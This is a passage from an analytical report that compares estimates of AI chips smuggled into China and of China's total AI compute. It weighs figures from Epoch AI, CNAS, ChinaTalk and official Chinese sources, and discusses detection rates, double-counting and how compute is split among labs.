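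The resale model follows CNAS in multiplying the number of vendors by the volume each one sells. For 2025, Epoch AI widened the range to 20 to 200 vendors because journalists had reported less about how many there were. It also allowed for much larger sales during the H20 ban, when one vendor, Gate of the Era, reportedly handled almost $400 million of chips. Some buyers smuggle chips without a vendor, so Epoch AI assumed that vendors handle about 82% of smuggled chips and scaled up the total to include the rest. The model gives a median of 700,000 H100e and an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

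Epoch AI combined the two estimates by averaging random draws from each, with more weight on the diversion model. The result is 660,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The combined median is closer to the median of the model with less weight. Epoch AI explains that both distributions have long tails of very high values, so averaging the draws pushes the median up.

The low end, 290,000, is more questionable because it is higher than the low end of either model. That happens when the two models' errors are independent and partly cancel. But if both models are too low for the same reason, such as journalists missing the same smugglers, averaging them doesn't correct the error. If the errors always moved together and the diversion model had at least half the weight, the interval would start at about 200,000 and end between 1.6 and 1.95 million, with a median between 530,000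 and 615,000.

### The detection rate

Nobody has measured what share of chip smuggling becomes known. Epoch AI assumes a median of 25% and a 90% interval of 10% to 80%, although a footnote gives the upper end as 60%.

To see how much this matters, suppose that an estimator accepts cases worth 140,000 H100e. This is an illustration, but it is close to what Epoch AI's discounts leave. Three-quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of Megaspeed's and all of the smaller cases, less 20%, come to about 150,000. The table also shows what happens if the estimator accepts every allegation in full:

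| Cases accepted | 80% detected | 25% detected | 10% detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140,000 H100e (illustration) | 175,000 | 560,000 | 1.4 million |
| 282,000 H100e (every allegation) | 353,000 | 1.13 million | 2.82 million |

Accepting every allegation doubles the estimate, while moving from the highest detection rate to the lowest multiplies it by eight. More court evidence about the known cases would therefore leave most of the uncertainty.

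Epoch AI based its assumption partly on research that finds detection rates of 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. It considers these better comparisons than drug smuggling because chip smugglers leave records. Customs officers may never learn of a drug package they missed, but an investigator who catches a chip dealer can search years of invoices, bank transfers and emails and find shipments that arrived long ago. In the Supermicro case, for example, prosecutors reconstructed purchases from 2024 and 2025.

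The comparison is still weak, because tax authorities can audit a random sample of taxpayers to estimate how much evasion they normally miss, and there is no public equivalent for AI servers. Grunewald and Fist write that the Commerce Department's export-control bureau had just one officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Enforcement that thin would suggest a detection rate below 25%, at least for the years when most of these chips were shipped.

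Very large smuggling schemes may be easier to notice than small ones. The company at the centre of the Supermicro case provided 5% of Supermicro's revenue in 2024 and 2025, according to The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026). If most smuggled chips pass through a few buyers of that size, investigators may already have found most of the volume, even if most smugglers remain undetected.

The detection rate also depends on when it is measured. Lui's alleged shipments took place in 2023 and 2024, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*, but prosecutors charged him only in autumn 2026. If other cases take as long, many from 2025 have yet to appear, and the share detected by April 2026 would be lower than the share eventually detected.

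### What a new case should change

The Supermicro indictment alone raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 by 30%, from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

Some increase in the estimate makes sense because a scheme this large rules out the lowest totals. But an estimate that already includes undetected smuggling should not grow by the full size of each new case. If 240,000 was a good estimate in February, it already allowed for schemes like this one, and the indictment mainly moved some chips from the unknown part of the total to the known part.

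A model with a fixed detection rate overstates how much a large new case should raise the estimate of total smuggling. The Supermicro indictment alone doubled the total on Epoch AI's list of cases, which would otherwise be about 141,000 H100e. At a constant detection rate of 25%, the implied total would also double, from 564,000 to 1.13 million. It is better to raise the detection rate as well, since the authorities have just shown that they can uncover a very large scheme, but how far to raise it is again a matter of judgement.

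Lui's arrest is a smaller test of using a fixed detection rate. If his servers held 8,500 H100s, a rate of 25% would add 34,000 H100e to the estimate, and three-quarters of that would represent smuggling by people nobody has identified. An estimator could just as reasonably add only the 8,500, or nothing.

### How independent the estimates are

The three estimates are fairly close, as Epoch AI's comparison shows. Epoch AI converted the CNAS estimate into H100e itself:

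| Period | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, chips | 136,000 | Uses CNAS | 169,000 |
| 2024, H100e | 103,000 | 140,000 | 159,000 |
| 2025, chips | None | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| 2025, H100e | None | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| Both years, H100e | None | 452,000 | 663,000 |

This agreement is weak confirmation because the estimates share much of their evidence. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure directly from CNAS and ran a similar simulation for 2025. Epoch AI's resale model uses CNAS's ranges for vendors and sales. Both ChinaTalk and Epoch AI drew on the Supermicro indictment and the Financial Times report. If the sellers who spoke to journalists in 2024 exaggerated their sales, all three estimates are too high.

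Epoch AI's diversion model relies least on the other estimates, since most of the computing power it counts comes from an indictment and customs records. Its median of 530,000 is closer to ChinaTalk's 452,000 than the combined figure is. But with a different, equally defensible detection rate, the two estimates would no longer be close.

The remaining differences come mostly from assumptions about chip type. ChinaTalk counts CNAS's 140,000 chips as 140,000 H100e, which would be right if all were H100s or H200s. According to Epoch AI, CNAS had assumed that about a third were A100s. Correcting this would reduce ChinaTalk's total to about 415,000 H100e. For 2025, Epoch AI estimates 30% more chips than ChinaTalk but 54% more computing power, because it assumes that about half of the chips were Blackwells.

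The same chips can also appear in several pieces of evidence. Five of Epoch AI's cases, totaling about 9,000 chips, are on both its diversion and resale lists, so adding the lists would count those chips twice. The overlap between the Supermicro case and the Financial Times report could be much larger. The $510 million of Supermicro servers went to China during the same months as the $1 billion of sales that the newspaper reported, and its reporters found that Supermicro's products were popular on the black market. About half of the $1 billion could therefore be the same hardware, or more, since resale prices are higher.

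Epoch AI avoids double-counting by averaging its two models instead of adding them. A reader who combines news reports, or adds the Malaysian trade gap to them, may count the same chips twice. For instance, *Bloomberg details web of Chinese AI companies with smuggled NVIDIA chips* (Moon, 2026) describes a network of companies linked to Alice Huang. This network may overlap with the Megaspeed case, since Huang once controlled Megaspeed, according to *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (AsiaOne, 2026).

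### Nvidia's objections

Nvidia says it expects its partners to comply strictly with the rules and that its own checks have led to prosecutions. It told Gerut that enforcement is "rigorous and effective". Grunewald and Fist note that Nvidia has also said illicit trade would burden its business.

The company can see orders, inspections and requests for support that outsiders can't, so its view deserves some weight. But it has not published a count, and it has an interest in playing down smuggling, since evidence of large-scale diversion strengthens the case for tighter controls on its sales. A prosecution also shows only that the authorities caught one group, and is little help in estimating how many others they missed.

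Nvidia calls diversion "a recipe for failure" because large systems are complex and the company doesn't service or support smuggled ones. ChinaTalk also questions how much of the smuggled compute is usable in large clusters, but adds that engineers outside Nvidia may be able to fix the problems. An eight-chip server is easier to run without the manufacturer's help than a 72-chip rack, and most of the smuggled chips in these cases seem to have been in ordinary servers.

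If Nvidia is right about the difficulties, smuggled chips will spend more time idle and go out of use sooner than chips with a warranty. The smuggling estimates count chips that entered China by the end of 2025 without subtracting those that have since broken down, so the number still working is lower by an unknown amount.

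## National totals from chip counts and from workloads

Chinese compute comes from four sources: legal imports, smuggled chips, Chinese-made chips and chips rented abroad. In April 2026, ChinaTalk added all four together and got about 2.8 million H100e. A day later, another ChinaTalk writer estimated the total from the work China's AI systems do and also got about 2.8 million.

The two writers didn't compare numbers until both had finished, and ChinaTalk took the match as a sign that it "may be on the right track". The match is weak evidence, though, because the workload estimate depends on a guess about how many chips sit idle. Other guesses that ChinaTalk considers plausible would have given estimates from 1.9 to 5.6 million. The calculation also seems to count some of the idle time twice.

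### Adding up the chips

| Source | Median H100e | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 463,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2,845,000 | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

As in its smuggling estimate, ChinaTalk got the range for the total by adding the low ends and adding the high ends. If the errors are independent, combining them in the usual way gives a narrower range of roughly 2.2 to 4 million. Some errors may also cancel. If an analyst counts Blackwells as smuggled when they are still in Malaysia serving Chinese customers, the smuggled total is too high and the rented total is too low by the same amount.

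ChinaTalk's count included chips that had burnt out, so it overstated the number still working. It also left out pending orders for H200s, but few of those chips had reached the mainland by November 2026.

Excluding chips rented abroad, the count is 1.82 million H100e, which is the figure to compare with estimates that cover only China.

### Working backwards from use

The workload estimate begins with inference, the running of finished models. ChinaTalk estimates that inference in China needs 237,000 H100e working around the clock. Businesses that connect their software to AI models account for about 50,000 of this, the recommendation systems of apps like Douyin and Taobao for 30,000, and surveillance, military and industrial systems for 45,000, the figure ChinaTalk is least confident about. Some 300 million casual users need only about 1,000.

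The rest of the calculation goes as follows:

| Step | Calculation | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Inference at any moment | Sum of the categories | 237,000 |
| Chips deployed for inference | 237,000 ÷ 55% | 431,000 |
| Chips deployed for training | 298 million chip-hours a year ÷ 2,336 hours | 128,000 |
| All deployed chips | 431,000 + 128,000, before rounding | 558,000 |
| Every chip China has | 558,000 ÷ 20% | 2.8 million |

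The 55% figure allows for low demand at night, spare capacity for busy hours, and chips sitting idle between requests. The 2,336-hour figure is based on the assumption that a training cluster runs for four months a year at 80% utilisation.

To estimate training hours, ChinaTalk started with the 2.788 million chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for V3 and raised that figure by half, because it believes Chinese labs have strong incentives to understate their compute. It then assumed a number of runs per year for five major labs, ten mid-tier labs and five state and military organisations, and added video models, self-driving simulations and other work. The total of 298 million chip-hours equals about 71 V3 runs at the raised figure.

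DeepSeek's papers offer no particular support for raising V3's hours by half, but cutting the whole training budget by a third would lower the final result only from 2.8 to 2.6 million. ChinaTalk may also have allowed too little for experiments, to which it assigned about 50 million hours beyond the overhead already included for each lab. Epoch AI found that final training runs made up only a minority of the research spending that two Chinese labs, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed before listing their shares.

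### Idle time counted twice

The last step in ChinaTalk's estimate matters far more. ChinaTalk describes the 20% as the share of all the chips China has ever bought that are doing any work at a given moment. It takes the figure from conversations and from the range that others commonly propose.

With that definition, one should divide the compute in use at a given moment by 20%. Inference uses 237,000 H100e. Training uses 298 million chip-hours over the 8,760 hours in a year, an average of 34,000 H100e. The total is 271,000 H100e, which gives about 1.4 million when divided by 20%.

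ChinaTalk instead divided the 558,000 deployed chips. That number already includes chips waiting between requests and training clusters standing idle for eight months of the year, and the 20% then allows for idle chips again. The choice of numerator halves or doubles the answer:

| Fleet utilisation | ChinaTalk's calculation | Dividing only the compute at work |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.6 million | 2.7 million |
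| 20% | 2.8 million | 1.4 million |
| 30% | 1.9 million | 0.9 million |

The 20% is unlikely to be the share of chips that anyone has put into service, although that reading would make the calculation work. It would mean that 80% of China's AI compute, about 2.2 million H100e, is in transit, in reserve or waiting for installation, even as Chinese companies pay smugglers well above the manufacturer's price and rent a million H100e abroad.

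Part of the fleet is probably badly underused. *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), a report from the state research institute CAICT, describes wide differences in how heavily Chinese AI data centres are loaded, especially among those built mainly by local governments or state-owned platforms. This supports a low utilisation figure for some sites but doesn't provide a national average.

The two estimates may not measure the same thing. A total for every chip China has bought should leave out rented ones, so the matching part of the chip count is 1.82 million, about a million below the workload result of 2.8 million. Fleet utilisation would have to be 31%, just above the top of its range, to bring ChinaTalk's calculation down to 1.82 million. But Chinese labs and users also create work for the rented chips, which the calculation does not subtract. The 2.8 million may therefore include rented chips,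 and "bought" may be loose wording.

### A check against token counts

The 237,000 at the start of the calculation is better supported. Chinese officials put the country's use of AI models at 100 trillion tokens a day at the end of 2025 and 140 trillion by March 2026, according to the Fujian government (2026). *2025年我国数据生产总量占全球超27%* (Liu, 2026) reports about 21,100 trillion tokens for all of 2025, an average of 58 trillion a day, which is consistent with rapid growth during the year.

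ChinaTalk assumed that one H100e handles 0.8 million tokens an hour for business customers. At that rate, 100 trillion tokens a day would require 5.2 million H100e, nearly twice its estimate of China's total. Yet its figures for casual users, at 1,000 tokens a day each, imply about 12.5 million tokens an hour per H100e.

The higher rate is more realistic. The open-source developers who replicated DeepSeek's serving system processed about 23.5 million prompt tokens, or generated about 10 million output tokens, per H100 per hour. At those speeds, 100 trillion tokens a day would require 177,000 H100s if all the tokens were prompts and 415,000 if all were output. Recommendation and surveillance systems would require additional chips, while smaller models would require fewer.

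ChinaTalk's estimate of 237,000 is reasonable, perhaps somewhat low, but ChinaTalk seems to have reached it partly through errors that offset each other. It probably underestimated both how many tokens businesses use and how many a chip can process. At the rate it assumed per chip, the 50,000 H100e for business customers would handle just under 1 trillion tokens a day, about 1% of the official total.

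ChinaTalk also projected the fleet to the end of 2026, at about 5 million H100e if inference doubles and about 11 million if it grows fivefold. The official token count rose 40% in the first three months of the year, a pace that would nearly quadruple it in twelve. China could not add chips that fast, since Epoch AI expects Huawei's entire 2026 output to be about 880,000 H100e. When token use grows faster than the fleet, operators put idle chips to use or get more tokens from each chip, so a fixed 20% increasingly overstates the fleet.

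### China's share of the world's compute

On 6 April 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk's 2.8 million would be 14% of the same world total of about 20 million H100e. (ChinaTalk calls this "about an eighth", but it is closer to a seventh.)

The two hardly disagree. Epoch AI counted only Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that reached Chinese customers through official channels, and ChinaTalk took most of its numbers for those chips from Epoch AI. Nearly all of the gap comes from what else each of them included. The following table starts with Epoch AI's definition and widens it, using ChinaTalk's figures except for smuggled chips, where it uses Epoch AI's median:

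| Chips included | H100e | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Official purchases of Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips | 1.16 million | 6% |
| Plus smuggled chips | 1.82 million | 9% |
| Plus chips from smaller Chinese makers | 2.03 million | 10% |
| Plus chips rented abroad | 3.05 million | 15% |

Smuggled chips raise China's share without raising the world total, which already includes them as Nvidia sales. China's share, 9% in the second row, would be 7% at the low end of Epoch AI's range for smuggling and 14% at the high end.

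Epoch AI has since corrected an error that had inflated the world total by about 1 million H100e (on 15 April) and added smuggled chips (on 30 April), according to its changelog (Epoch AI, 2026). The smuggled chips appear only when a user switches on a setting, so China's share on the standard chart still excludes them. The share in the third row is close to the figure of about 10% that Epoch AI found from customs records.

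China's share had been falling before the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's April analysis. China's total can grow quickly while its share shrinks, because the rest of the world is also buying more. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

### The official figure

The Chinese government publishes its own total. In January 2026, a vice minister of industry said the country's "intelligent computing power" had reached 1,590 exaflops in 2025 (an exaflop is 1,000 petaflops), according to Xinhua's *China home to over 6,000 AI firms in 2025* (2026). As with the local figures for Xinjiang and Inner Mongolia, the number of chips this implies depends on the numerical precision assumed. The total equals 0.8 million H100s at 8-bit speed or 1.6 million at 16-bit.

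According to Gao (2026), in *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二*, the government's National Data Administration specified in its annual report in June that the national figure is for 16-bit precision. The official total is therefore equivalent to about 1.6 million H100s. If local governments use the same precision, the official figure for the data-centre cluster around Ulanqab and Hohhot is compatible with Epoch AI's estimates for the two campuses there.

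Differences in numerical precision can also distort year-to-year comparisons. The previous edition, the National Data Administration's *数字中国发展报告（2024年）* (2025), put national computing power at 280 exaflops. That figure used 32-bit numbers and covered computing in general, so the increase to 1,590 exaflops doesn't measure real growth.

The official total of 1.6 million is 12% below ChinaTalk's figure of 1.82 million for chips inside China. This comparison is more useful than the one between ChinaTalk's two estimates, because the Chinese government presumably doesn't take its numbers from Epoch AI. The official total would naturally be somewhat lower, since Epoch AI counts a chip when its maker books the sale, which can be months before anyone switches it on.

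It is less clear which machines the government counts. Companies might not report smuggled chips. Without those chips, ChinaTalk's count for China would be 1.37 million, which is below the official total. Or the government might include gaming cards and old processors that ChinaTalk leaves out.

Later figures suggest that the official count is not a precise measurement either. The ministry's total was 788 exaflops at the end of June 2025, according to Gu (2025), in *China's intelligent computing power ranks among the world's top*. The figure for March 2026 comes from Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026), and Xinhua (2026) and the Internet Info Agency (2026) give two different totals for June 2026:

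| Date | Exaflops | H100s at 16-bit speed | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of June 2025 | 788 | 0.80 million | Gu |
| End of December 2025 | 1,590 | 1.61 million | Gao |
| End of March 2026 | 1,882 | 1.90 million | Xinhua Daily Telegraph |
| End of June 2026 | 2,185 | 2.21 million | Xinhua |
| End of June 2026 | 2,400 | 2.43 million | Internet Info Agency |

The total doubled in the second half of 2025, a gain of about 810,000 H100e. Epoch AI's estimates put Huawei's output and smuggling together at about 1 million H100e for the whole year, so the gain would take up most of that supply. Companies may have installed many chips late in the year, or more data centres may have started reporting. In February 2025, Gu reported that the research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur expected a much lower total for the year, 1,037 exaflops.

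The government can directly observe only part of this capacity. A state monitoring platform covered 857,000 petaflops in December 2025, according to *我国建成高质量数据集超10万个,规模超890PB* (Gao, 2025). If that figure is also for 16-bit computation, it is 54% of the official total, and the rest presumably comes from reports by companies and local governments. The two totals for June 2026 differ by about 217,000 H100s, several times the largest claim for DeepSeek.

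### From country to lab

None of these totals shows how much compute a particular lab has. Epoch AI's ownership data group all Chinese customers together. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute individual developers use, but covers only five American ones. The largest, OpenAI, used about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, nearly as much as ChinaTalk counted in all of China.

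Estimating a lab's compute from its parent group's total is difficult even for American companies. Google owned about 5 million H100e, and Epoch AI estimates that its lab, Google DeepMind, used between 1.0 and 2.5 million, or a fifth to a half. The range is this wide even though Google publishes accounts and Epoch AI has studied its data centres closely. For ByteDance, an outsider would have to estimate the group's total with much less information, then guess how it divides the chips between model research, Douyin's recommendations and cloud customers.

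Some of those cloud customers are competing labs. Chinese start-ups can rent from Alibaba and ByteDance, and Moonshot has advertised for someone to procure cloud computing, according to Wu and colleagues. If Moonshot rents 10,000 chips from Alibaba, adding Alibaba's holdings to Moonshot's access would count those chips twice. The division between labs that own chips and labs that rent them is also changing, because MiniMax, Moonshot and DeepSeek have all advertised for people to build or procure data centres of their own.

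Labs that sell shares to the public have to disclose more. An outside analyst could convert the research spending that MiniMax and Z.ai reported into chip-hours by dividing it by a rental price. For example, $100 million at $2 an hour would pay for 50 million chip-hours, or about 5,700 chips running all year. That chip count is an average for the year, and it would halve if the lab paid $4 an hour. DeepSeek has published no such accounts.

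Much of the national total may be of little use to the leading labs. CAICT writes that pre-training a large model takes a cluster of at least 10,000 chips with exaflops of computing power, while centres with hundreds of petaflops are enough for fine-tuning or running models. A hundred petaflops is only about 100 H100s. China had 42 clusters of 10,000 chips or more at the end of 2025, according to the National Data Administration's June report.

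The best-known labs do not necessarily have the largest clusters. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is plausible. The chips could be equivalent to 38,500 H100e if they match Huawei's 910C, or 7,500 if they are more like Alibaba's T-Head chips. An analyst who divided the national total among labs according to the fame of their models would probably give Meituan very little.

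Dividing the national total equally works no better. ChinaTalk's workload estimate assumes that 20 labs and state organisations train large models. An equal share of 2.8 million H100e would be 140,000, whereas the cautious estimate for DeepSeek and High-Flyer in early 2025 was 13,200. ChinaTalk's tiers of labs can't show how the total is divided, because they are assumptions that went into the estimate.

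A national total also can't confirm or refute a claim about a lab of DeepSeek's size. Fifty thousand H100s would be less than 2% of ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million, which has a 90% interval 3 million wide. The totals can only expose exaggerated claims about the largest companies. For instance, a million H100e held by ByteDance inside China would be more than half of everything ChinaTalk counted there.
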